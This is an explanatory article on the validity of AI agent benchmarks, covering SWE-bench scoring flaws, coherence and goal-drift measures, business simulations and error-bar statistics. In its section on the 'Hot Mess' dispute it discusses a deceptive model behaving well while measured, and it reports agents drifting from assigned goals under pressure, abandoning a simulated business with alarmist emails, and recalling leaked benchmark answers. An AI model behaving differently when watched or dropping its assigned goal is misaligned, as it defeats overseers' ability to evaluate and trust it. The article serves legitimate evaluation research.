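# How far AI agent benchmarks generalise to long, realistic tasks

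## What is an agent benchmark, and what does it mean to generalise from one?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, sees the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes or its budget runs out. Agents repair software, answer customers, search the web and operate ordinary desktop programs. An agent benchmark, also called a task suite, is a set of tasks for an agent, together with the environments it works in and the rules for scoring its results. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and also rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

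Solving the tasks in a benchmark has little value in itself. Human programmers fixed the bugs in the best-known software benchmark years ago, for example. The score matters because it indicates how well an agent might do work it has not done yet. Generalising from a benchmark means using results on its tasks to make a claim about other tasks, other conditions, or both.

### One repair task from start to finish

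Many Python programs use a library called requests to fetch web pages. Every web request includes a method, a short word such as GET. A user reported that when a program running under Python 3.4 supplied the method as raw bytes, the library turned it into the text b'GET', including the letter b and the quotation marks, and the request failed with the error "404 Not Found". A programmer fixed the bug and added tests for it.

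In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this repair and 2,293 others into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, it modified the project's tests, and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run on the requests bug, which shows how the parts of a benchmark work together. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, was also called SWE-agent. It offered short commands for finding, viewing and editing files. It showed at most 100 lines of a file at once, discarded edits with syntax errors, and cut all but the last five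 results to one line each. The environment was a copy of the project as it stood before the human fix, with a command line. The instructions were the user's report followed by general advice, such as to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. Each run could cost at most $4.

The agent needed ten commands. It looked for the file that the report named, opened it, searched it for the faulty function, jumped to line 428 and added code that decodes bytes into text. Then it created a small script, filled it with a request that used a byte-string method, ran it, got a success code, deleted it and submitted the change. (It had ignored the advice to reproduce the bug first.)

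A program scored the agent's change by running tests on it. The agent never sees these tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch damage to the rest of the project. The agent's change passed them all, so the task counted as solved. But Yang and colleagues noticed that the agent had written its own version of a function that the library already had and the human fix used. This made the code a little harder to maintain, which the score doesn't measure.

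An agent benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. Changing the scaffold can change the score greatly. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a 300-task subset of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The tasks an agent solves can also vary from run to run, even when its score barely changes. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on those 300 tasks, each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of them, but the agent solved 32.7% at least once. This is one reason to measure an agent's coherence separately.

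The requests task is a structured scenario, meaning that its designers fixed the starting state, the possible events and the scoring rule in advance. Real work is seldom like this, but structured scenarios have practical advantages. Anthropic points out that a team can run thousands of these tests after every change to its product, and repeat them exactly, without putting users at risk. Two laboratories can compare results because their agents faced the same bug. Researchers can also change one thing and keep everything else the same. When Yang and colleagues let the model see whole files instead of 100-line windows, the share of solved tasks fell from 18.0% to 12.7%. That effect would have been hard to measure in a live deployment, where the same bug rarely appears twice. Anthropic also warns that these tests can create false confidence when they do not match real use.

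### From passed tests to expected performance

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument and write the inference from it as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only when some assumptions A also hold. Their examples are models that predict labels or outcomes, but the same reasoning applies to agents. They compare the argument to a bridge with several spans, an image from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing. If one span fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others are sound.

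Generalising from a bug-repair benchmark starts with the claim that the agent passed the benchmark's tests. The next claims are that it repaired the bugs being tested, that it can repair bugs of that kind, and finally that it will repair them in a particular company, for particular users.

Kane's account, which *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises, begins with scoring, which here assumes that a pass means a working repair and a fail means a faulty one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested this assumption on the 500-task version of SWE-bench that human reviewers had already cleaned up. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type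 hints. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that didn't use that name failed.

Scoring can also err in the agent's favour. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests check so little that an unfinished repair passes. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a starker case from a review of ten agent benchmarks, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

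Generalising from these bugs to other bugs of this kind starts as a statistical problem. Let sᵢ be 1 if the agent solves task i and 0 if it does not. The observed success rate on n tasks is p̂ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. We want to estimate p, the expected success rate on a new task from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow us to use p̂ as an estimate of p: the system under test is independent of the test tasks, the tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough tasks.

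Publicly available tasks put the first of these conditions at risk. A model that has seen the answers will have a p̂ above its p. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate software release that had introduced it.

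The condition about draws limits what p refers to. Jimenez and colleagues' filter let through about one pull request in forty. The resulting sample consists of bugs that somebody reported, fixed and tested in popular, well-maintained Python projects. It includes no other programming languages and mostly leaves out bugs that nobody has managed to describe clearly.

Anyone who makes a claim about bug repair in general has to assume that performance holds up when the projects, languages or grading method change. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a lesson from ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet is therefore stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model errs. The ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two agents,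 but someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it errs. Rankings may also be less stable for agents than for image classifiers, because a change of scaffold can multiply an agent's score by ten.

The last step, to a particular deployment, assumes that conditions there match the test in everything that affects success, or that the deployer knows how the differences affect it. The requests bug came with a clear report, and nobody else was editing the file. In a company, the report may be wrong, a colleague may be halfway through rewriting the same module, and a reviewer may send back a fix that duplicates an existing function. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also warns that a grader that looks only at the final result can miss harmful or expensive behaviour along the way. Whether to deploy the agent also depends on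 how serious its errors would be. A success rate that is acceptable for draft code under review may be far too low for sending payments.

These faults bias scores in both directions. Overly strict tests and poor scaffolds make agents look weaker than they are, while leaked answers and lax tests make them look stronger, so no standard correction will convert a benchmark score into a real-world success rate.

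### Kinds of validity

The word "generalisation" causes confusion because it has different meanings in test theory and machine learning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that in test theory it concerns whether a result would recur in other experimental settings, whereas in machine learning it usually describes a property of the model.

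The target domain of a claim about an agent is the whole range of tasks and conditions that the claim is about. The claim that an agent "repairs reported bugs in Python libraries" has a much smaller target domain than the claim that it "does the work of a software engineer". Coverage is the share of the target domain that a task suite samples along a stated dimension, such as task length or programming language. OpenAI's annotators judged that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. The suite covers only one programming language, Python.

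Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is supposed to measure. The get_annotation task lacks it because passing depends on whether the agent guesses a name correctly or remembers the original fix.

A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover all the relevant parts of the property it is meant to measure. Caban's example of one that falls short is a benchmark for tool use that counts only successful calls to other programs, because those are easy to grade automatically. Such a gap can affect the agent's behaviour as well as its score. While testing web search, Anthropic found that a team that checks only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

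Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. It is a form of criterion validity, which compares a score with an outside standard. One example, from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is whether an agent's score on a set of common customer questions predicts how satisfied real customers will be. Testing this requires data on real customers. Some properties have no accepted standard, so *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its framework.

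External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test's own tasks and conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers name the populations, tasks, time frames, settings and AI versions to which they extend a finding. Small details of a test can change its results. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on customer-service tasks, in which an agent's success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

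All these judgements depend on the claim being made. Suppose a benchmark of hacking skills stops every agent after a small number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that this limit makes the measurement itself invalid if the claim is about what the agent can do in general. If the claim is only about this model with this scaffold and this token budget, the measurement is valid but may not hold under other budgets.

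### Three meanings of task length

A task's length can mean the time a skilled person would need to complete it, the fewest steps a perfect agent would need, or the time or tokens an actual agent uses. The 50% time horizon, a widely quoted measure of progress, uses the first definition.

These measures differ for the requests bug. The agent used ten commands. A perfect agent that knew where the fault was could have opened the file, edited the line and submitted in three commands, or four if it had to search for the line. Human time depends on the person's experience, though the minimum number of commands does not. A developer new to the library might need half an hour, mostly to work out why Python 3.4 behaves differently from Python 2.6, while a maintainer who remembers the existing function might need two minutes.

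How much an agent spends depends heavily on its scaffold. Without the commands for searching and jumping, the agent would have had to scroll to line 428 one window at a time, making the run longer for the same task. Heavy spending is often a sign that a run is going badly. In the full test by Yang and colleagues, 266 of the 1,589 runs in which the agent submitted its own work succeeded, compared with 20 of the 630 in which the agent reached the $4 limit and the program submitted any existing edits.

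The number of interdependent steps in a task matters more for coherence than how long the task takes a person. An expert might need five hours to understand a bug that takes one line to fix. A person might also need five hours to process 300 expense claims, at a minute each, under a policy that changes halfway through and with totals that must agree at the end. Only the expense claims require even a perfect agent to stay consistent over hundreds of actions.

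## What does coherence mean in an AI agent, and how is it measured?

An agent that processes 300 expense claims can be incoherent in several ways. If a company ran it five times on the same claims, it might approve a different set each time. Within one run, it might start by applying the company's policy and end by approving whatever the staff complain about most. Or it might follow the policy but leave the most urgent claims until last and miss the payment date.

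Researchers use "coherence" for several properties, but they test for each separately. They measure consistency by repeating a task many times and comparing the results. They measure how well an agent keeps to a goal by putting it under pressure to do something else. They usually measure its strategy over time by letting it run a simulated business and counting the money at the end.

### Consistency across repeated attempts

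A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, while a muddled model should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much each kind of failure contributes to models' errors. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same question many times. The attempts differed in the random choices made in generating text and, on some tests, in the worked examples in the prompt.

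Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For a model f and a set of questions q₁, q₂ and so on:

Error-incoherence = Σᵢ Variance(qᵢ, f) / Σᵢ Error(qᵢ, f)

The result is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

Suppose two models each answer both of two multiple-choice questions 30 times per question. Each question has four options, and the right answer to both is A. The steady model always answers A to one question and B to the other. The variable model answers A 15 times on each question, and B, C and D five times each. Both models get half of their answers wrong.

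Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the right one. If A is right, the error is 0 for A and 1² + 1² = 2 for any other option. The variable model's average answer to each question is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Its squared distance from the right answer is 1/4 + 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/36 = 1/3, which is the bias term. Half of the model's answers have an error of 2, so its average error is 1. The remaining 2/3 is variance.

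| Model | Error on both questions | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Variable | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 2/3 |

The difference matters in practice. Taking the most common of the 30 answers would give the variable model a perfect score and leave the steady model where it was. (Statisticians call this measure of error the Brier score. The paper's main results use another measure, cross-entropy, but the overall pattern was the same with both.)

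For software repair, Hägele and colleagues ran each model 30 times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recorded which of the hidden tests passed. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, its error is 1 − p, its bias term is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, which for a single test is p. Over the whole benchmark, it is roughly the chance that a failed test would pass in another run. A faulty test that no correct repair can pass therefore counts as bias in the model. The method assumes there are no such tests, but OpenAI's audit found many in the same 500 tasks.

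The other main tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; and a set of safety questions, for example about whether a model would accept being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered each question at least 30 times, which was enough for stable averages over a whole benchmark but not necessarily for any single question.

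The clearest finding is that, on every type of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect in the opposite direction, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

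Averaging several of o4-mini's answers on GPQA helped more, reducing variance in proportion to the number combined. An agent that has already sent a payment can't use this remedy, because it can't go back and try again.

The findings on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, with a lot of noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

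These results have two limits as evidence about today's agents. First, the models came out in the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Second, bias is defined only relative to a target answer. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how much of the error was bias. Error-incoherence is likewise undefined for a task such as "improve our onboarding process" unless somebody decides what counts as the right result.

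### The dispute over error-incoherence

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the AI safety forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model that rarely errs is rated highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is rated perfectly coherent.

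Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the point about the broken model and apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post. The revised post clarifies that the measure covers only the make-up of errors, not their number or the consistency of successful runs. In another reply, in the comments on RobertM's critique, the research team suggested a more exact name, "cross-sample error-consistency", and listed other kinds of coherence it hadn't studied, including whether the errors within a single run resemble each other.

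RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that in two of three settings, more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent. But one of those two settings is a survey of 15 people's opinions, and the other is the experiment with small models and an optimisation algorithm. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" in their revised post, which is the fairest summary for language models doing ordinary tasks.

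They also disagree about what the results imply for more powerful AI. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM replies that such a model would behave well while people were measuring it. If so, its errors during the test would reveal nothing about its aims, and a high error-incoherence would not be reassuring.

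The finding on length has held up better, though one commenter called it trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes, and mistakes are variance. The arithmetic for software tests shows that this doesn't follow. If every test had the same pass rate p, making the tasks harder would lower both p and error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rises instead, so the finding does tell us something about how agents fail.

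*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better objection, which is that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the four options, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. The link between length and scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions best. Longer attempts were also less consistent on SWE-bench, which has no answer options, but a longer repair may also have more ways to go wrong.

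The link between reasoning length and coherence may also depend on which kind of consistency is measured. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probability a model gives for an event matches the one implied by its probabilities for the underlying possibilities. Across 130 test cases, reasoning length did not predict how well they matched, and the two most coherent models reasoned least.

### Keeping to a goal

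Repeating a task shows whether an agent reaches the same result each time, but not whether its aim changed along the way. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this change of aim, which they call goal drift, in a simulated investment firm. The agent manages a portfolio with a stated goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each stock suits either that goal or the rival goal of maximising profit, so every purchase shows which one the agent is pursuing. The agent receives emails and news articles that push it towards the rival goal but never order it to switch.

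The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. Then:

Drift through actions = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. Negative values count as zero, so an agent with no real drift can have a small positive average by chance.

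In some runs, the agent had to pursue profit until the firm reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. For these runs, the researchers also measured drift through inaction, meaning how much of the final portfolio was still in stocks that suited the temporary profit goal, again compared with the baseline.

Arike and colleagues tested four models with 20 seeds each, where a seed is a number that fixes the random events in a simulation. All four drifted, but the amount depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt said only that the goal was profit, drift under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

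Switching back from a temporary goal was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through actions in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

Agents probably drift because they copy their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense responses. This explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

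*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a third critique of the Hägele paper, argues that one incoherence score may mix cases where an agent loses track of early instructions, fails to look for information it needs, or has the wrong values. It predicts that losing track of instructions is the main cause, because instructions lose influence as the text grows. The filler experiment suggests that distance from the instructions does little harm by itself, at least in these older models, and that the content of the text in between matters more. The essay also proposes a direct test, which is to repeat the relevant instructions just before the critical decision and see whether the error disappears, but it reports no results.

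In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the original simulation on newer models, with 10 seeds per experiment. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models they tested showed practically no drift over 30 steps, under pressure that made GPT-4o mini drift.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Several of them continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. This matters when one agent continues another's work. But all the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the different seeds measure how much the newer models varied, not how often such handovers go wrong.

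Some of what these experiments count as drift may be something else. In one version, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't clearly say that the budget included current holdings, but not when the prompt was clearer. In another version, they rewrote the goal in the prompt halfway through without announcing the change, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the original goal. These agents failed to follow instructions, but they acted consistently with their earlier behaviour.

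Results also varied by setting. In a simulated emergency room, tested with five seeds, nearly all the models returned to their assigned goal after taking over from an agent that had drifted from it. The goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition, so a perfect score for keeping to it required ignoring how ill the patients were.

### Strategy in simulated businesses

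In the investment simulation, the right action is always fairly obvious. Running a business also requires an agent to plan, remember what has happened and recover from its mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests these abilities by having an agent stock a single simulated vending machine and keep it profitable.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, which ended after about 18 simulated days, it assumed that its orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then looked for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails warning of "critical business failure", announced that the business was closing and later complained about fees charged after the closure. The collapse began with one false belief about a delivery, which can be seen from the log but not from a bank balance.

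*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that *Vending-Bench* gives its agents feedback too quickly, since a badly chosen price reduces sales the next day. In the *YC-Bench* simulation, an agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000, eight employees and six clients. It chooses jobs, assigns staff and pays wages that rise with every completed job. About a third of the clients offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a job from them, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and a page of its own notes. If it forgets to note a bad client, it can still look up each client's record, but it has to think of doing so.

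He et al. ran 12 models once on each of three seeds, for a total of 36 runs. Three models consistently finished above their starting capital: Claude Opus 4.6 (averaging $1.27 million), GLM-5 ($1.21 million) and GPT-5.4 (more than $1 million). Two others made a profit on average. Fourteen runs ended in bankruptcy. The gap between the successful and unsuccessful models is large, but three runs per model are far too few to rank Opus above GLM-5, especially as one Opus run ended with only $750,000.

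The logs show agents failing in several ways. Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of money, then accepted a job from a client for whom it had never completed one successfully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Over the run, it had about seven jobs open at once, which spread its staff too thinly. He et al. present these failures as a gap between reasoning and action. However, their prompt told every agent to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", so Sonnet was following its instructions when it broke its own rule.

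He et al. found that note-taking was the strongest predictor of success. It isn't enough by itself, since Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but still went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The scaffold also matters. In a further experiment with four models, when the agent could see 30 past turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled, but GPT-5.4 did worse.

Later simulations involve larger businesses. MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench, both from 2026, cover online selling, and *AutoVend* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a network of vending machines, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested in *AutoVend* did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. Fixed rules are perfectly consistent and don't drift from their goal, so an agent that earns less than they do is losing more from its mistakes than it gains from its flexibility.

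### Do the measures agree?

None of these studies measured the same agents in all three ways, and the models in the Hägele, Menon and *YC-Bench* studies don't overlap. The closest to a direct comparison comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested in both Arike and colleagues' experiments and *Vending-Bench*. It was the best of the four models at returning to its assigned goal in the investment simulation, yet it abandoned its vending business in one run and managed it well in another. An agent can apparently be very good at resisting a rival goal and still fail when it misunderstands what is happening. But the two tests differ in many other ways, so this single case is suggestive and doesn't establish a correlation.

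*YC-Bench* also shows that an agent can behave steadily without having a good strategy. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a job, assign all eight employees, start work, move time forward. It never went bankrupt and finished with an average of $394,000, but it accepted 12 jobs from the trap clients and failed all of them. It was more consistent than Opus by most everyday standards, but Opus, which kept revising its notes, earned about three times as much.

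Each measure also misses something. Error-incoherence compares only final results, so two repairs that pass the same tests count as identical, even if one agent worked steadily and the other went off track for an hour. Goal-drift scores show which goal the agent's investments served, but not whether they were good investments. Final funds combine planning, arithmetic, memory and luck in one number, so researchers can't tell from a low figure whether the agent lost track of its goal or pursued it badly. They have to read the logs to find out, as He and colleagues did for four of their models.

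In Menon and colleagues' investment simulation, each seed changes the available stocks and the messages the agent receives. An agent's results may therefore differ between seeds because the agent is inconsistent or because some situations are harder than others. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the agent many times on the same seed, as Hägele and colleagues did with each question. That is cheap for a multiple-choice question, but a single run of Opus 4.6 on *YC-Bench* cost about $86, so 30 runs on each of three seeds would cost over $7,000 for one model.

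## How much can a small set of scenarios show?

Long runs are expensive, so tests of coherence tend to be small. The goal-drift experiments used between 5 and 20 seeds, and the start-up simulation used three. A researcher with a budget for 200 runs could run 20 scenarios ten times each to see how consistent the agent is in a few situations, but running 200 scenarios once each would give a much better idea of how it does across many.

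### Variation between tasks and between runs

A score is uncertain for two reasons. Other tasks might have been easier or harder, and another run on the same tasks might have gone better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For n tasks with k runs each:

Standard error = √((V_tasks + V_runs/k) / n)

V_tasks is the variance in the agent's true success rate across tasks. V_runs is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent passes a task with probability x, the variance between its runs is x(1 − x), which is zero if the agent always passes or always fails and highest if it passes half the time. When the tasks are a random sample, the measured score usually falls within two standard errors of the true score.

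METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes some realistic numbers. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose its success rates in the three groups were exactly 1, 0 and 0.5, for an average of 0.5. Then:

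V_tasks = (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) / 3 = 1/6

V_runs = (0 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 1/12

| Plan | Total runs | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 11.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 200 | 9.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 9.1 points | 0 |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |

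Extra runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from V_runs. Even unlimited runs on 20 tasks leave a standard error of 9.1 points, because those tasks may not be typical.

The last column leaves out V_tasks because that column concerns only the tasks in the set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

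*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a researcher with a fixed budget should use as many tasks as possible, and repeat them only after running out of new ones. The paper also includes a simpler formula that treats every run as independent. For 20 tasks with ten runs each, that formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 9.4, so anyone who uses it will be far too confident in the result.

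They also measured how much of the variance came from differences between tasks on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools. On the hardest questions, these differences accounted for 63% of the variance for GPT-5, close to the two thirds in the example above, but only 30% for the older GPT-4o. The best balance between tasks and runs therefore depends on the agent.

One run per task isn't enough to measure coherence, however, because it can't separate consistent failures from occasional ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of settings. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

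Overall scores also varied between runs. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the settings. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, did not make the scores stable. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be luck, even on 500 tasks.

Longer tasks may need more repeat runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in web applications, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks that involved several applications, because small early differences had more chances to grow.

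### Scenarios from the same template

Researchers often write a few templates and produce many scenarios by changing the names, numbers and places. If an agent misunderstands one version of a template, it will probably misunderstand the others, so each extra version adds less information than a scenario built from a new template would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For templates with m scenarios each:

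Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between templates. Dividing the number of scenarios by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scenarios that would be equally informative.

Suppose a team makes 200 scenarios from ten templates and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the set gives about as much information as 19 independent scenarios. Making 2,000 scenarios from the same ten templates would raise that number only to about 20. With the same ρ, 20 scenarios from four templates give about as much information as seven independent ones.

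Repeated runs of one task form a cluster in the same way. In the GPT-5 example, ρ is 2/3 and there are ten runs per task, so the design effect is 7. The 200 runs on 20 tasks therefore give about the same precision as 29 runs, each on a different task, and the standard error is again 9.4 points.

The loss varies greatly between tests. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, using results from Anthropic's models. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the naive one.

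Correcting for the design effect requires estimating ρ, which is hard to do with four or five templates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that the standard correction needs about 50 clusters because it tends to understate the error with fewer. A team with only a few templates is better off writing new ones than relying on the correction.

### When an agent never fails

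The usual standard error for a pass rate p̂ on n tasks is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If the agent passes every task, this is zero, as if 20 successes proved that it could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars of this type for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, the result in statistics that justifies them for large samples.)

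A better approach is to work out which failure rates would make a perfect record unlikely. An agent with a true failure rate of p passes n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all 20 scenarios, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 14%. An agent that fails in one situation out of eight would have about a 7% chance of passing all 20. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 scenarios without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many episodes a control system must complete without failing before it is certified.

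Templates raise the limit, to roughly 36% if 20 clean scenarios are worth only seven independent ones. Repeated runs don't lower the limit much. If an agent passes all ten runs of each of 20 scenarios, the limit for new scenarios is still about 14%, because the set may have missed situations in which the agent always fails. Putting all 200 runs into the formula gives 1.5%, which applies only to those 20 scenarios.

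Developers who report zero failures or zero dangerous successes are often counting different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several of these reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts per task ranged from 5 to 30. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials.

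Requiring zero failures can also give the wrong verdict. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested each robot skill on 100 episodes and failed any skill that triggered a single safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would pass this test 37% of the time. When the researchers retested four borderline cases on 300 new layouts each, two of the original verdicts held up, one failure was probably bad luck, and one case remained too close to call.

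### Why an error bar does not fix a biased sample

All these formulas assume that researchers draw their scenarios at random from the target domain. In practice, they usually pick scenarios that are convenient to build, easy to score or likely to provoke the behaviour they want to study. Error bars don't capture the effect of these choices, because they measure only the chance variation from random sampling.

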